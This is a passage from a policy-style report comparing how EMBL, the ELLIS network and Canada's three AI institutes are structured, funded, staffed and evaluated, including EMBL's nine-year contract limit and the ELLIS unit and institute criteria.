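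Conditions also differ between EMBL's sites, even though they belong to one organisation. In 2022, PhD students and postdocs in Barcelona complained that pay differed between sites, and Heard replied that EMBL was working on it (EMBL, 2022). Scientists in Hamburg complained that central approval of studies with human samples was a severe bottleneck. EMBL cannot simply use a local hospital's approval procedure because, as an intergovernmental body, it has to make its own ethical decisions.

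The refurbishment of EMBL's Rome site showed how much power a host country has. The work began in 2023, fell badly behind and then stopped. EMBL could not recruit new group leaders or a permanent head until it was finished, although the site had been under an interim head since March 2020. Heard called on the Italian government to invest, and wrote that EMBL and its Council would have to start considering contingency plans, which she did not specify.

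The 2026 panel named lack of space as the Barcelona site's most serious problem and asked for urgent action. Birney promised to look for a solution with Spain. The 2022 panel had noted that expanding the site would require a new agreement with the host. No host country has a veto over the annual budget, but either of these two countries could delay the growth of its own site.

### The changes of leadership in 2025 and 2026

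Heard left EMBL for the Francis Crick Institute in London. In March 2025 Peer Bork, the director of the Heidelberg site, became interim Director General, with Birney as executive director. That November the Council chose Hyman to start on 31 March 2026, according to MPI-CBG's *Anthony Hyman to become next EMBL Director General* (2025), a notice from his institute in Dresden. Bork died on 16 January 2026, and Birney led EMBL for the ten weeks until Hyman's start date. The Council also had a new chair and two new vice-chairs from January, according to Science|Business' *Virginijus Šikšnys named chair of EMBL Council*.

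EMBL's regular work continued. Panels reviewed a Heidelberg research unit in May 2025 and the training programme in March 2026, and Bork and Birney responded much as Heard would have. EMBL admitted a new class of PhD students, and its researchers produced 692 publications in 2025. Funding was less at risk than it might have been because the member states had already agreed a plan to the end of 2026. The interim leaders needed the Council to approve annual budgets, but no single government could block approval.

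Some appointments took longer. Heidelberg's cell biology unit had been under two interim heads since December 2024, and in May 2025 its reviewers told EMBL to start looking for a permanent one without delay. Bork and Birney had opened the search by September. The Heidelberg site also needed a new director after Bork's promotion, and it still had an interim head in May 2026. In his reply to the training panel, Birney did not settle whether EMBL should award degrees. Rome's delays came instead from the stalled building work, and the limits on hiring young group leaders came from a shortage of money.

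The changes do not appear to have delayed the next five-year programme, which is due to begin in 2027 as the planning cycle requires. Bork and Birney oversaw much of the drafting, and in the annual report Birney described EMBL as "actively" finalising it in 2026. Hyman took office nine months before the start of a plan that others had largely prepared. He will need unanimity to alter it once the Council has approved it, although a programme written as a broad guideline leaves him room in hiring and spending.

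This was a fairly easy test because nobody had to settle a public quarrel between member states, and both interim leaders already knew the organisation well. Bork had been at EMBL for more than 30 years, far longer than the nine-year limit allows most scientists. An institution that applied the limit to everyone might not have had anyone with his experience to step in.

### Weighing the nine-year limit

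The limit exists partly to keep the research fresh. Heard called the steady arrival of young group leaders a major advantage because they bring new ideas and techniques. Vacancies also let EMBL change direction without dismissing anyone. A site can replace a departing specialist in one method with someone who works on a different problem, whereas a university with permanent professors might wait decades to do the same.

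The other purpose is to spread trained people across Europe. Of the 6,006 former staff and fellows whose location EMBL knows, 81.5 per cent live in member or associate states. This fits its founding promise to strengthen national science, but it is limited evidence that the rule works. The total includes technicians and administrators, and many of the scientists would have left at the end of a PhD or fellowship anyway. EMBL also does not report how many originally came from a member state.

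Hyman's career is an example of what the supporters hope for. According to EMBL (2026), he worked in Heidelberg from 1993 to 1999, mainly as a group leader, then became a founding director of a Max Planck institute in Dresden. He now returns with experience of running an institution elsewhere.

However, EMBL regularly loses people it would like to keep. The 2024 panel on genome biology said the unit, which had become top-heavy, was losing some of its most successful scientists, though their departures also made room for younger ones. Two years later, reviewers of another Heidelberg unit called its recent loss of expertise in computational biology a significant challenge. They did not attribute every departure to the limit, since scientists also leave for better posts or retire.

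Turnover disrupts a small site more than a large one. If all seven of Barcelona's group leaders stayed for exactly nine years, one would leave about every 15 months. If hiring then stopped for two years, the site would lose one or two groups, and perhaps the only person there who knew a particular technique. Heidelberg would lose the same proportion of its groups but would more often have someone left who could take over. The 2022 panel suggested that Barcelona might eventually need nine or ten groups to ensure continuity.

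The reviewers complained that posts stayed empty while EMBL waited for money or for a building. They did not report a shortage of applicants, and Heard was confident that Hamburg could attract good candidates. A laboratory with permanent staff can survive a hiring freeze of two or three years largely intact, but one that limits how long staff can stay begins to shrink at once because it cannot replace those who leave.

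The scientists carry some of the risk. A group leader has nine years to build a team, publish and find another job, and may spend part of the last few looking. In 2024 Heard planned extra checkpoints after four or five years to help people prepare. Later panels asked EMBL to strengthen mentoring for those near the end of their term, and Hyman agreed in 2026.

EMBL already makes exceptions by giving some staff open-ended contracts, and the 2026 panels wanted it to use them more deliberately. In Barcelona, they suggested a second group leader on such a contract because the head, James Sharpe, had too many duties. In training, they asked EMBL to work out which posts need continuity. Another panel asked EMBL to be more open about how people get these contracts. When most of a site's scientists are due to leave, someone has to remember how the site works, and one or two permanent staff may be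 enough at a site with seven groups.

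## How ELLIS links research units across Europe

The researchers who founded ELLIS wanted an organisation like EMBL but built a network instead. ELLIS selects its members, brings them together and lets them use its name, but it does not employ them.

### What the founders asked for

ELLIS began with an open letter that leading European machine learning researchers published on 24 April 2018. Almost all recent progress in AI has come from machine learning, the training of models on data. The researchers feared that Europe was losing its best people in the field. North America had many of the top laboratories and PhD programmes, and American companies kept trying to hire the leading scientists who had stayed in Europe.

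The letter published by ELLIS (2018), with later additions, asks for an intergovernmental organisation and names EMBL as the model. It does not mention CERN. An earlier version, ELLIS's *Initiative to establish a European Lab for Learning & Intelligent Systems*, suggested France and Germany as possible first partners. The proposal later welcomed any country with strong researchers.

The founders planned laboratories in several countries, each at a leading academic site. A laboratory might receive about €100 million for infrastructure and an annual budget that rose to €30 million during its first ten years, the scale of a major institute of Germany's Max Planck Society. Ten laboratories would have cost €300 million a year to run, not far below EMBL's total spending in 2025. Host countries would pay for local infrastructure and running costs, and the founders hoped the European Union, governments,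 foundations and companies would fund fellowships and students.

ELLIS would make all the appointments, and scientists from other countries would form each selection committee to keep national politics out. Unlike EMBL, which limits employment to nine years, ELLIS would offer permanent posts early and decide on junior scientists within four years. The founders wanted this because they expected to compete with companies and American universities for staff.

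Another group of researchers published its own letter that June. Its initiative, then called CLAIRE, covered every branch of AI and included a new central facility with advanced equipment but no permanent scientific staff. The two groups agreed to endorse each other's plans, but ELLIS kept to machine learning and to laboratories with their own scientists.

No treaty followed, but in December 2018 the researchers formed the ELLIS Society, which ELLIS (2018) described as a professional association. Science|Business still reported at the time that ELLIS would run physical laboratories in a handful of countries. Four months later, however, ELLIS's *Leading European AI scientists issue a call to action* (2019) acknowledged that a laboratory on EMBL's model would need national governments to commit strongly and coordinate with one another. It suggested that willing countries set up a working group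 and that existing institutions host smaller "units" in the meantime.

The units began as an interim measure and became the network. According to Bits&Chips, ELLIS chose the first 17 from 28 proposals, and by September 2020 it had launched 30 (ELLIS, 2021). In its first call for proposals, ELLIS had expected these sites to raise the money for the full laboratory together. That has not happened, but the network has kept growing. In November 2026 ELLIS counted 52 sites in 21 countries, 16 research programmes, more than 2,300 members, and 701 Fellows and Scholars, its titles for leading researchers.

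### How a group becomes a unit

Most units start with scientists who already work near one another. The rules published in May (ELLIS, 2025) require a unit to have at least five principal investigators, scientists who lead a group and can supervise PhD students. At least three must be Fellows or Scholars, or clearly good enough to become one. No gender may account for more than 85 per cent of the Fellows and Scholars. The hosts provide premises and administrative services, and appoint someone to handle publicity and a coordinator, who preferably works at least half-time.

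Applicants describe all this in a proposal of no more than eight pages. ELLIS also asks every participating institution for a letter, signed by a rector, dean or other legal representative, that commits the institution to the criteria for at least five years.

If the proposal meets the formal requirements, at least three Fellows review it. A selection committee then considers the reviews and advises the ELLIS Board, which makes the decision. Reviewers and committee members cannot come from the applicants' country, so rivals for the same national funding do not judge one another. The reviewers also check that the group has at least five existing links with ELLIS researchers, such as joint papers or shared students. A promising group that does not meet the full standard can join as an associate unit if an established unit supports it.

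A university that employs five successful AI professors probably already spends enough on their groups to meet ELLIS's budget requirement. A unit must have at least €1.5 million a year, of which at least €500,000 pays permanent researchers and the rest covers their teams and travel. The total can include grants from funding agencies and money from companies, and none of it has to be new. ELLIS estimates that a unit with five principal investigators may have 25 to 50 people, so the minimum is €30,000 to €60,000 per person.

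Each member unit pays the Society €20,000 a year, and its scientists agree to review other people's proposals. In an early position paper, ELLIS also expected each unit to put at least €300,000 a year towards network activities such as exchange visits and workshops. The 2025 call doesn't include that figure, although the FAQ on the ELLIS website still does. Units would have spent much of that money on activities they organised themselves, so the Society's own income may not have changed much.

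If all 52 sites paid the standard fee, the Society would collect about €1 million a year, enough to pay for an office but not for a set of research groups. That is less than 1 per cent of what EMBL receives in ordinary contributions.

An ELLIS unit can cover a whole state. The newest German unit, approved in May 2026 for North Rhine-Westphalia, joins seven universities and the research centre in Jülich, according to the University of Bonn's *ELLIS Approves New AI Unit in NRW* (2026). ELLIS used to require a unit to be in one city, but dropped that rule in the 2025 call. It now encourages applicants to cover a whole region or country, and discourages new units that would compete with existing ones nearby. Because Germany already had several units, the applicants had to justify another.

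The unit will have more than 40 principal investigators, eight times the required minimum, and over 300 PhD students and postdocs. Juergen Gall, a Fellow at Bonn, meets the requirement for a director and coordinates the unit with a board of co-directors from the other institutions. Its researchers will work on open-source foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that others can adapt, and on making machine learning reliable enough for hospitals and power grids. They also have a connection to JUPITER, the supercomputer at Jülich. The university did not publish the reviewers' assessment or a budget, so it is hard to know which criteria counted most.

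The unit has about as many research leaders as EMBL's Heidelberg site, but the people who run it have much less power. Each university employs its own professors, so Gall cannot move a post from Cologne to Aachen to fill a gap in the research.

### Renewal after five years

Units have to reapply after five years. In April 2026 ELLIS (2026) announced that 25 units had been renewed for another five years. It judged them on their achievements and plans, their size and scientific quality, and gender diversity. The other three criteria concerned participation in the network: a unit's part in the PhD programme, its contribution to the Society, and its joint work with ELLIS researchers elsewhere. A strong department could therefore lose its place if it ignored the rest of the network.

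The Modena ELLIS Unit, a member since 2020, has described how it went through this process. The unit consists of researchers from two Italian universities and the supercomputing centre CINECA. All three institutions confirmed their support, the unit submitted a detailed application, and the Board approved it on the committee's recommendation. The committee praised the number of Fellows and Scholars, their collaboration with the network, the unit's links with industry and its attention to diversity. Scheuer (2026), in *Successful Extension of the ELLIS Unit Freiburg*, lists much the same reasons for extending the German unit.

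Neither unit reported any criticism, and ELLIS did not say in its announcement how many units had applied. ELLIS had launched 30 units by September 2020, so most of the oldest ones evidently passed. A unit missing from the list may not have failed, because units can merge or, like Helsinki's, become the foundation of something larger. Outsiders can learn much less from these renewals than from EMBL's published reviews. ELLIS's only real sanction is to take away the name.

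### Programmes without laboratories

A researcher can belong to both an ELLIS unit, which brings together people in one place, and an ELLIS programme, which brings together people in different countries who work on the same subject. A climate scientist might share a unit with experts in robotics and computer vision, and a programme with climate scientists in five other countries. Programme subjects include the theory of learning, health, climate science and human-centred AI.

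ELLIS's founders copied the idea from CIFAR's programme Learning in Machines and Brains. Its fellows each received 30,000 Canadian dollars a year to use as they wished and met at two workshops, usually alongside a major conference. According to ELLIS's position paper, this small network advanced the field and gave its researchers a common voice, which helped bring about Canada's national AI strategy. Yoshua Bengio, one of the programme's leaders, reviewed the proposals for the first 11 ELLIS programmes with CIFAR's help.

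Without a laboratory, a programme's leaders can still organise workshops, nominate Fellows, present results to the public and find partners for a grant application. But they can't employ a team, buy processors or tell a member to work on a different problem. In 2019 ELLIS asked governments for €2 million a year for each programme, partly to give researchers money they could spend freely. At that rate, today's 16 programmes would cost €32 million a year, about 30 times what the Society could collect in membership fees.

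ELLIS researchers have instead built separate projects on the network and applied for EU funding. The first, ELISE, received €12 million of the €50 million the European Commission was investing in AI research networks, according to FCAI's *The European Commission offers significant support to Europe's AI excellence*. ELLIS Unit Freiburg's *ELIAS* reports that ELIAS, a project on AI and sustainability, has 35 partners in 17 countries and €11 million for four years. Split equally, that would give each partner about €79,000 a year, roughly enough for one researcher. Only institutions that belong to an ELLIS unit can apply to join ELIAS's virtual research centre, so membership gives them access to money as well as contacts.

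The project closest to AI safety is ELSA, whose members study secure and safe AI, technical robustness, privacy protection, and human oversight. ELLIS's *ELSA Expands* reports that fifteen more institutions with ELLIS ties joined after the project won an extension. ELSA did not have to find and vet every new partner from scratch, so a safety laboratory that also recruited from an existing network could add universities quickly.

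Dependence on such grants makes it harder to sustain a research agenda. Four years of funding can cover a PhD but is too short to support a career, and the funder chooses the general subject. Because ELLIS lacks core funding like EMBL's, two Fellows can try out an idea together only if their universities or existing grants have money to spare.

### Students with two supervisors

The PhD and postdoctoral programme creates closer ties than a workshop can. Each PhD student has two supervisors from the network and spends at least six months with the one abroad, though the founders originally wanted students to spend at least a year at another site. Applicants can approach many laboratories across Europe with a single application, which helps those at less famous universities.

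A student who works in two laboratories carries methods from one to the other, and the supervisors have to keep talking until the thesis is finished. EMBL's shared postdocs have a similar effect but are a minority there, whereas at ELLIS supervision across borders is the norm. ELLIS expects every principal investigator in a new unit to supervise or co-supervise at least one ELLIS student, and it takes the PhD programme into account when a unit applies for renewal. But each student connects only two groups, and nobody at ELLIS decides which connections would help the research most.

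More than 1,900 people from 81 countries applied to the programme in 2022, according to an ELLIS white paper on its institutes, and in its summary of 2025, ELLIS (2026) reports a 43 per cent rise in applications. These figures indicate high demand but don't measure where students go afterwards. The programme had 578 PhD students and postdocs in 2025, according to the ELLIS annual report. Some did not come through the central competition, because Fellows, Scholars and other unit faculty can also nominate people who already work with them.

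Money limits the programme too. In 2019 the scientists wanted central ELLIS funds to pay half the cost of each student, and estimated that 200 students would require €10 million a year. The Society's fees would cover about a tenth of that. Partners with their own funding have helped. In 2025, for example, ELLIS joined a new doctoral programme in which the Max Planck Society pays for the students and ELLIS researchers can serve as additional advisers.

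### Who makes decisions for the network

The ELLIS Society's main decision-making body is a Board of nine researchers. In 2025 the Society voted to confirm a newly elected Board for two years, and Serge Belongie of the University of Copenhagen succeeded Bernhard Schölkopf, an ELLIS co-founder, as president. The Board sets strategy with a group of area directors, gives final approval to units and decides which institutions may call themselves ELLIS institutes.

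Unlike EMBL's Council, the Board has no government delegates, so the scientists do not have to bargain with ministers over every new site. The arrangement also means that no minister has promised the Society money, and each government can decide separately how much to spend on the sites in its own country.

The Board's members have a stake in its decisions. Nuria Oliver, the vice-president, directs the Alicante unit, and Samuel Kaski directs the institute in Finland. The guidelines keep reviewers from assessing proposals from their own country but do not extend this rule to the Board. The Board may well follow it anyway, but a laboratory that handed out large budgets would need to put the rule in writing.

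Fellows and Scholars do much of the Society's work without pay, including assessing new candidates. According to a call for nominations published by SCAI, Sorbonne University's AI centre, the title of Scholar expires 15 years after a researcher's PhD unless ELLIS has promoted the holder to Fellow. A unit or programme director can also report someone as inactive, which makes that person an alumnus. These rules keep the list of names up to date, but unlike EMBL's nine-year limit, they do not create vacancies for people in new subjects, because former Scholars keep their university jobs.

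Belongie has made fundraising a priority for 2026. He wants to keep the tradition of volunteering but add full-time staff where the pressure is greatest. Volunteers can run a yearly competition for titles or student places, but they are less suited to work that needs someone available every day, such as managing large grants.

### The institutes

ELLIS institutes are the network's attempt to build the laboratories that its founders had in mind, with their own money, staff and buildings. In its white paper, ELLIS admits that founding them "proved harder" than expected when it approached governments. It lowered its aims, as a comparison of the original plan with the minimum standards for units and institutes shows:

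| | Laboratory in the 2018 letter | Unit | Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | Rising to €30 million | At least €1.5 million, including outside grants | About €10 million or more |
| Size | Small at first | At least five principal investigators | At least ten groups of 5–10 people |
| Commitment | Long-term | Five years, renewable | At least ten years, ideally permanent |
| Employer | ELLIS | Host institutions | The institute, usually a separate legal body |

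The first institute opened in Tübingen, Germany, in 2023. The state of Baden-Württemberg had already endorsed the founders' ideas and set aside funds, but the institute needed a €100 million donation from a private foundation to get started. The donation persuaded the state to contribute up to €2.5 million a year for the building and administration. The foundation's money funds only science, through endowed fellowships that combine a paid post with the title of ELLIS Fellow or Scholar. At the minimum spending rate of €10 million a year, the donation would last ten years, not counting investment income.

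The recruitment rules give ELLIS more influence over the institute than it has over a unit's hosts. A committee at the institute considers each candidate for both the job and the ELLIS title, then sends its recommendation to the committee that approves Fellows for the whole network. Successful candidates receive both. The institute cannot lower its standards to fill a post quickly without breaking the rules. Its scientists do little or no routine teaching, which makes the posts more attractive to people who could work at a company.

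ELLIS wants its institutes to put people before programmes by hiring excellent scientists and letting them choose their research, though an institute may still have a distinct profile. This policy would suit a safety laboratory only up to a point, because a laboratory that had promised a government to test a new model within a month could not wait until one of its scientists chose to do the work.

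Finland opened the second institute in November 2025. The education ministry, Foundation PS (set up by the entrepreneur Peter Sarlin) and other public and private sources fund it, and its researchers can use the LUMI supercomputer. In *ELLIS Institute Finland officially launches at Turku AI Summit*, Price (2025) reported that the institute had hired ten professors and would soon be "300 strong". The 300 includes researchers already in Finland, so it overstates how many people the institute added. Kaski said the institute studies the fundamentals of applied AI, with early work on probabilistic machine learning and genetic modelling.

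The Finnish institute works with several universities rather than gathering everyone on a new campus. It grew out of the Helsinki unit, and ELLIS cites it as the example for units that cover a region or country. A government could copy this arrangement by adding professorships and shared services to existing departments. This would avoid the delay of building a campus, but the institute's leaders would have to share control of some researchers with their universities.

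By the end of 2025, more than seven years after the open letter, ELLIS had two institutes and 42 units. In November 2026, 59 entrepreneurs and scientists called for the European Union and its member states to jointly fund more such institutes, according to IO+'s *LeCun, ElevenLabs, DeepL urge EU to put AI in the next budget* (2026). Schölkopf was among the signatories, so the appeal is not an independent assessment of the existing two.

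### Whether membership changes research

The evidence that ELLIS changes what its members do is thin, and most of it comes from ELLIS. Its annual report counts 1,584 joint papers in 2025. Many members work together, but ELLIS selects people who already do. The reviewers of a new unit look for existing links, and ELLIS's *Guidelines for Evaluating Fellow and Scholar Nominations* list joint papers and shared students among the things to consider. A unit's renewal also depends on joint work. The total does not separate papers that came about through ELLIS from those that members would have written together anyway.

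A fairer test would compare how often the same researchers worked together before and after they joined. Another would compare the units that ELLIS admitted with the groups it turned down. ELLIS rejected 11 proposals in its first selection round, presumably from groups strong enough to think they had a chance. If the admitted groups later collaborated across borders much more than the rejected ones, membership would be a likely cause.

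Grants are open to the same objection as papers. In 2025, 217 members, about one in nine, held awards from the European Research Council, which funds individual scientists based on their proposals. ELLIS treats such awards as a sign of excellence when it chooses members of a unit, so they should be common among members. The Commission's reviewers gave the ELISE proposal top marks, but they were judging a plan. ELSA's extension is somewhat better evidence, since it came after the project had started.

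The founders' main worry was that scientists were leaving Europe. The headline figures for 2025 cover members, papers, grants and social media, but not how many researchers stayed, returned or turned down a job in America. The ten professors in Finland are better evidence than the joint papers that ELLIS helps keep scientists in Europe, because an institute with money can create posts that would not otherwise exist. But to judge whether it kept these ten, one would need to know where they came from and what other offers they had.

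One could object that ELLIS provides prestige without adding capacity, because a university can form a unit from the professors, buildings and grants it already has, then advertise itself as part of a European laboratory. ELLIS acknowledges in its white paper that the label attracts sites because it makes them more visible and helps them recruit and raise funds. It set minimum standards for the institutes partly to protect the name.

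ELLIS's strategy implies that prestige can lead to capacity. The idea of an ELLIS institute helped attract a donor and a state government in Tübingen, and membership makes researchers eligible for some European projects. This argument is reasonable for sites that have obtained new money, but weaker for a unit whose budget would have been the same without the label. Even there, students may gain a second supervisor and a period abroad.

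ELLIS also argues that AI research, unlike particle physics, does not depend on one expensive and unique machine, and that a central body could cut researchers off from the industries and people they should serve. The argument works well for mathematics or experiments on small models, but less well for training large models. In 2019, ELLIS scientists warned that a shortage of computing was limiting their impact, and they asked a country the size of Germany to invest €25 million in computing that year. ELLIS has since called for an intergovernmental laboratory with several centres and high-performance computers, so it objects to a single campus, not to shared machines.

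Governments have recently begun to pursue that larger ambition, partly outside ELLIS. In November 2026, ELLIS announced that it was a partner in the European Laboratory for Artificial Intelligence, a distributed, virtual institution with 17 sites in 17 countries that the European Commission had chosen to support. On 2 December, seven states, including France, Germany and Italy, launched a separate non-profit laboratory, the European Future AI Initiative. Schölkopf sits on its advisory committee.

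According to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle*, a consortium of states will own the new laboratory, which will recruit researchers, choose projects and allocate computing time among them. The founding states are considering contributing 100 million processor-hours a year for five years, or about 11,400 processors running continuously. Private partners have promised €800 million over the same period, partly in computing time and engineering help, though the cash share is not yet clear. The states have not announced which sites will supply the processors, or whether researchers will be able to use enough of them together for the largest experiments.

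## How Canada's three AI institutes share a national programme

Canada's federal government funded the national programme from the start, whereas ELLIS's founders did not get most of the money they requested from governments. In 2017 the federal government launched a national AI strategy with C$125 million, much of it for researchers connected to three institutes: Amii in Edmonton, Mila in Montreal and the Vector Institute in Toronto. CIFAR, whose small research network ELLIS copied for its own programmes, runs the competition for the main research awards but does not run the institutes.

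### Why the money went to three cities

CIFAR, a federally funded non-profit based in Toronto, began supporting AI research in 1983. For decades it backed university researchers in machine learning while most of the field thought the approach was a dead end (Hemmadi, 2022, *Canada bet big on a national AI strategy. Is it paying off?*). By the early 2010s, better algorithms, faster computers and larger datasets had made machine learning the dominant approach. In March 2013, Google bought a year-old company founded by University of Toronto professor Geoffrey Hinton and two graduate students. American companies then hired many more professors and students from Canada.

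University administrators and business executives lobbied Ottawa for a response. David McFarlane, then policy director to the innovation minister, told Hemmadi that the government found AI easy to back. Choosing locations was harder because "there were active regional lobbies," he said, and the government had to accommodate them within a single national programme. It settled on three hubs, each with a pioneer of the field in the top scientific role.

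| | Amii | Mila | Vector Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | Edmonton | Montreal | Toronto |
| Leading scientist at the launch | Richard Sutton | Yoshua Bengio | Geoffrey Hinton |
| Main strength | Reinforcement learning | Deep learning | Machine learning, including medical uses |
| Revenue from non-federal sources | 47% | 53% | 52% |
| Shared computer | Vulcan | TamIA | Killarney |

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Deep learning uses neural networks, which pass data through many layers of simple calculations. The two fields overlap, and researchers at all three institutes use both, so the institutes divide AI less sharply than EMBL's sites divide biology.

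The presence of a leading scientist seems to explain the choice of cities better than lobbying does. By 2019 AI companies and laboratories had also clustered in Waterloo and Vancouver, according to the *Evaluation of the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2.0* (2025) by ISED, the federal innovation department that oversees the strategy. Yet neither city has a national institute. Lobbying more plausibly explains why the government chose all three cities instead of one.

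Two of the hubs already existed in some form. Amii traces its history back nearly 25 years, and Bengio's group in Montreal is older still, while Vector was new in 2017. The strategy gave the two existing groups money and a national role. This was much quicker than building a laboratory, but it meant the government could not design the institutes to fit together.

### Who pays the institutes

Each institute is a separate non-profit with its own board and chief executive. No body like EMBL's Council governs all three, and nobody can move a research group from Edmonton to Toronto or tell Mila to give up a subject. The federal government influences them through contribution agreements, which are contracts that set out what a recipient must do and report in return for funding.

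The first phase of the strategy ran from 2017 to 2022. *CIFAR expands AI research chairs, announces new research programs* (Galang, 2019) reports that the chairs programme, which supports individual scientists, had a budget of C$86.5 million, 69 per cent of the total. The second phase, worth C$443.8 million, runs from 2021 to 2031 and spreads the money more widely. CIFAR gets C$208 million over ten years, and five industry-led innovation clusters get C$125 million for commercial projects. Another C$40 million pays for computing and C$8.6 million for work on technical standards.

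The institutes get C$60 million of the second phase's funding directly. According to ISED's *Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, each can receive up to C$20 million over five years, and the government later added C$24 million over three years from 2025–26. This money is meant to help businesses use AI and to turn research into products. Federal support for the institutes' research comes through CIFAR, which uses its share to fund the chairs and maintain research and training centres at all three.

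An institute therefore has two federal funders with different aims, and federal money is only about half of its revenue. The rest comes from provinces, industry partners and fees for services. Amii fell slightly short of the federal target of 50 per cent from non-federal sources. Hemmadi reported in 2022 that Vector had 46 industry sponsors, 35 of them Canadian, including the country's five biggest banks.

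This mix of funding protects the institutes if one funder withdraws. It also gives them a lot of work besides research. They trained between 37,000 and 47,000 people a year from 2022–23 to 2024–25, many through online courses, and smaller companies wanted more help than the institutes could give. A province that funds an institute presumably wants local companies to benefit, so the institute's managers have more reason to serve nearby clients than to build projects with the other two institutes.

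### What CIFAR decides

CIFAR administers the research and talent part of the strategy. It appoints the chairs, brings them together once a year and holds a symposium for the three institutes. It runs summer schools and awards short-term "catalyst grants" for new collaborations, according to its *The Pan-Canadian AI Strategy*. CIFAR also administers research funding for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, a federal programme.

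CIFAR does not control the institutes' budgets, their chief executives or their work with companies. The innovation department, ISED, makes its own agreements with the institutes and the industry clusters, and a separate organisation handles computing. CIFAR's president described it in the *Statement on Canada's National AI Strategy* (2026) as "the national hub that aligns the strengths" of the institutes. That description is fair for research, but people ISED interviewed reported some confusion over whether CIFAR was supposed to coordinate everything.

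A coordinating body with money to give can do more than one that relies on goodwill. CIFAR's catalyst grants require applicants to work with a chair and with people at other institutions. One recipient began working with four new collaborators, at McGill, the University of British Columbia, the University of Toronto and Caltech. Another worked with academics at Waterloo on a project that would not otherwise have happened. These are only two cases, and the department chose them in consultation with people in the programme. Still, they provide evidence of new links, which ELLIS's count of joint papers cannot.

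Recipients also praised the grants for quick approval and light paperwork. Both matter to researchers at different institutions who want to try an idea, because a full grant application may take longer than the experiment.

### One chair from nomination to renewal

Richard Sutton holds a Canada CIFAR AI Chair, a renewable five-year research award. He is a professor at the University of Alberta and helped develop modern reinforcement learning. In 2022 he was Amii's chief scientific advisor.

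According to CIFAR's *Canada's top international AI talent grows to 80*, the three institutes nominate researchers for chairs and international reviewers assess them. Amii would therefore have nominated Sutton, and it can use its nominations to strengthen some subjects over others. Nomination is the closest the institutes come to EMBL's power over appointments. But a nominee also needs a job, and the institute usually cannot provide a professorship itself.

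The reviewers come from outside Canada's institutes. For the first 29 chairs, they included scientists from Google, DeepMind, Microsoft, Facebook, Stanford and Princeton, according to Research Money's *CIFAR unveils first cohort of AI chairs*. They can recognise good work and have no stake in whether Edmonton gets more chairs than Montreal. But some worked for companies that were hiring Canada's researchers, an awkward position for judges in a programme meant to keep those researchers in the country.

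CIFAR appoints each chair after the review, and the university remains the employer. Each chair is affiliated with one of the institutes and receives five years of dedicated funding (Brooks, 2025, *CIFAR welcomes new and renewed Canada CIFAR AI Chairs*). The award pays for research and helps the holder train students. Many chairs work outside the three cities, at universities such as Waterloo, Sherbrooke and Laval, which extends the institutes' reach.

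Some chairs also have a company affiliation. CIFAR lists Dzmitry Bahdanau under McGill University, Mila and the software company ServiceNow. Sutton told Hemmadi in 2022 that he spent most of his time at DeepMind, the Google sister company that had chosen Edmonton for its first foreign laboratory in 2017. DeepMind later closed that laboratory, but Sutton kept his university post and his chair, which the government renewed in May 2026.

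He was one of 22 researchers renewed that month, alongside 20 new appointees, according to BetaKit's *Canada injects millions into AI research program amid "global war" for talent*. The government announced C$24 million for the 42 awards. If that covers all five years, the average is about C$571,000 per chair, or C$114,000 a year, which might support two or three graduate students. A chair therefore needs other grants to run a group as large as the one EMBL's core funding supports.

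Renewal of a chair depends on an assessment after five years. A CIFAR job advertisement lists these assessments among the duties of the programme's staff. A researcher who fails loses the research money but keeps the professorship, so a chair is less risky for the scientist than an EMBL post with its nine-year limit. CIFAR can also redirect its money without moving researchers.

Chairs can redirect their own work more quickly. Several people told ISED that stable, flexible funding let researchers change subject at short notice, citing AI safety as an example. But researchers make that choice themselves, so neither CIFAR nor the institute could order a chair to test a particular model, even if a government urgently needed it.

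### The federal evaluation

The fullest assessment of the programme comes from the innovation department's own Audit and Evaluation Branch. It is dated January 2025, but the date is probably a mistake, because the evaluation covers the period up to 31 March 2025 and includes results for the 2024–25 financial year.

The evaluators reviewed documents, earlier research and programme data, carried out four case studies, interviewed 38 people and used five surveys. Of the 120 chairs surveyed, 72 (60 per cent) replied. Among the institutes' industry partners, the response rate was 30 per cent at Mila and Vector and 20 per cent at Amii. Vector ran the survey of its own partners.

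Almost everyone the evaluators consulted had a stake in the programme. They interviewed six managers at the department, 14 executives or board members of organisations it funded, 15 chairs or members of the international advisory committee, and three members of a CIFAR programme committee. Given their stake, the chairs could be expected to rate the strategy highly, and 84 per cent of those who answered thought it extremely important. The evaluators did not compare chairs with similar researchers without an award, or survey people who had left Canada.

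Sixty-five per cent of surveyed chairs, or about 47 people if all 72 answered the question, said that CIFAR's networks and programmes had influenced the direction of their research. Researchers who want their funding to continue have a reason to praise the programme, but less reason to claim that it changed what they study. The figure suggests that regular contact can shape research without anyone giving orders. It does not measure whether the chairs' work became more alike or moved in different directions.

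The funding also mattered. Forty-two per cent of respondents said their research would not have happened without CIFAR's support, and about half said the scope, quality or timing of their work would have suffered. When the evaluators asked what was most beneficial about the programme, 85 per cent named the freedom to recruit researchers and students, 79 per cent named interaction with the institutes, and 77 per cent named interaction with other chairs. CIFAR's meetings probably work partly because the people who attend have money to act on what they hear.

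The programme data show steady growth:

| | 2021–22 | 2022–23 | 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada CIFAR AI Chairs | 113 | 121 | 129 |
| Active research teams at the institutes | 175 | 288 | 360 |
| Graduates whom chairs supervised | – | 254 | 310 |

The number of teams more than doubled in two years while the number of chairs rose by 14 per cent. The chairs' grants cannot account for most of the added teams. Other funders may have paid for them, or the institutes may have given affiliations to teams that already existed. ELLIS can grow in the same way.

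The evaluators were more critical of how the parts of the strategy fit together. Coordination among the programmes was mostly informal. Interviewees saw the lack of central coordination as a major gap and wanted the department to take a stronger role. Having several smaller organisations let each one specialise and spread projects more evenly across the country, but it duplicated some work and cost more to manage and oversee. The evaluators' first recommendation was that the department find ways to improve cooperation among the programme's parts and with its other AI schemes.

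This criticism applied mainly to links between different kinds of organisation, such as the institutes and the industry clusters. Interviewees disagreed somewhat about regional disparities, but most thought the structure balanced regional strengths with national coherence. CIFAR brings people together on the research side, and its chairs were mostly satisfied with that work. Coordination was weakest where no organisation was clearly responsible for it.

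International work was one such gap. CIFAR staff and others said that it had become essential, especially on responsible AI, but that the second phase had not provided for it. CIFAR and the participating institutions were paying for it from their own budgets, and the evaluators recommended that the department consider specific support for it.

### Three shared computers

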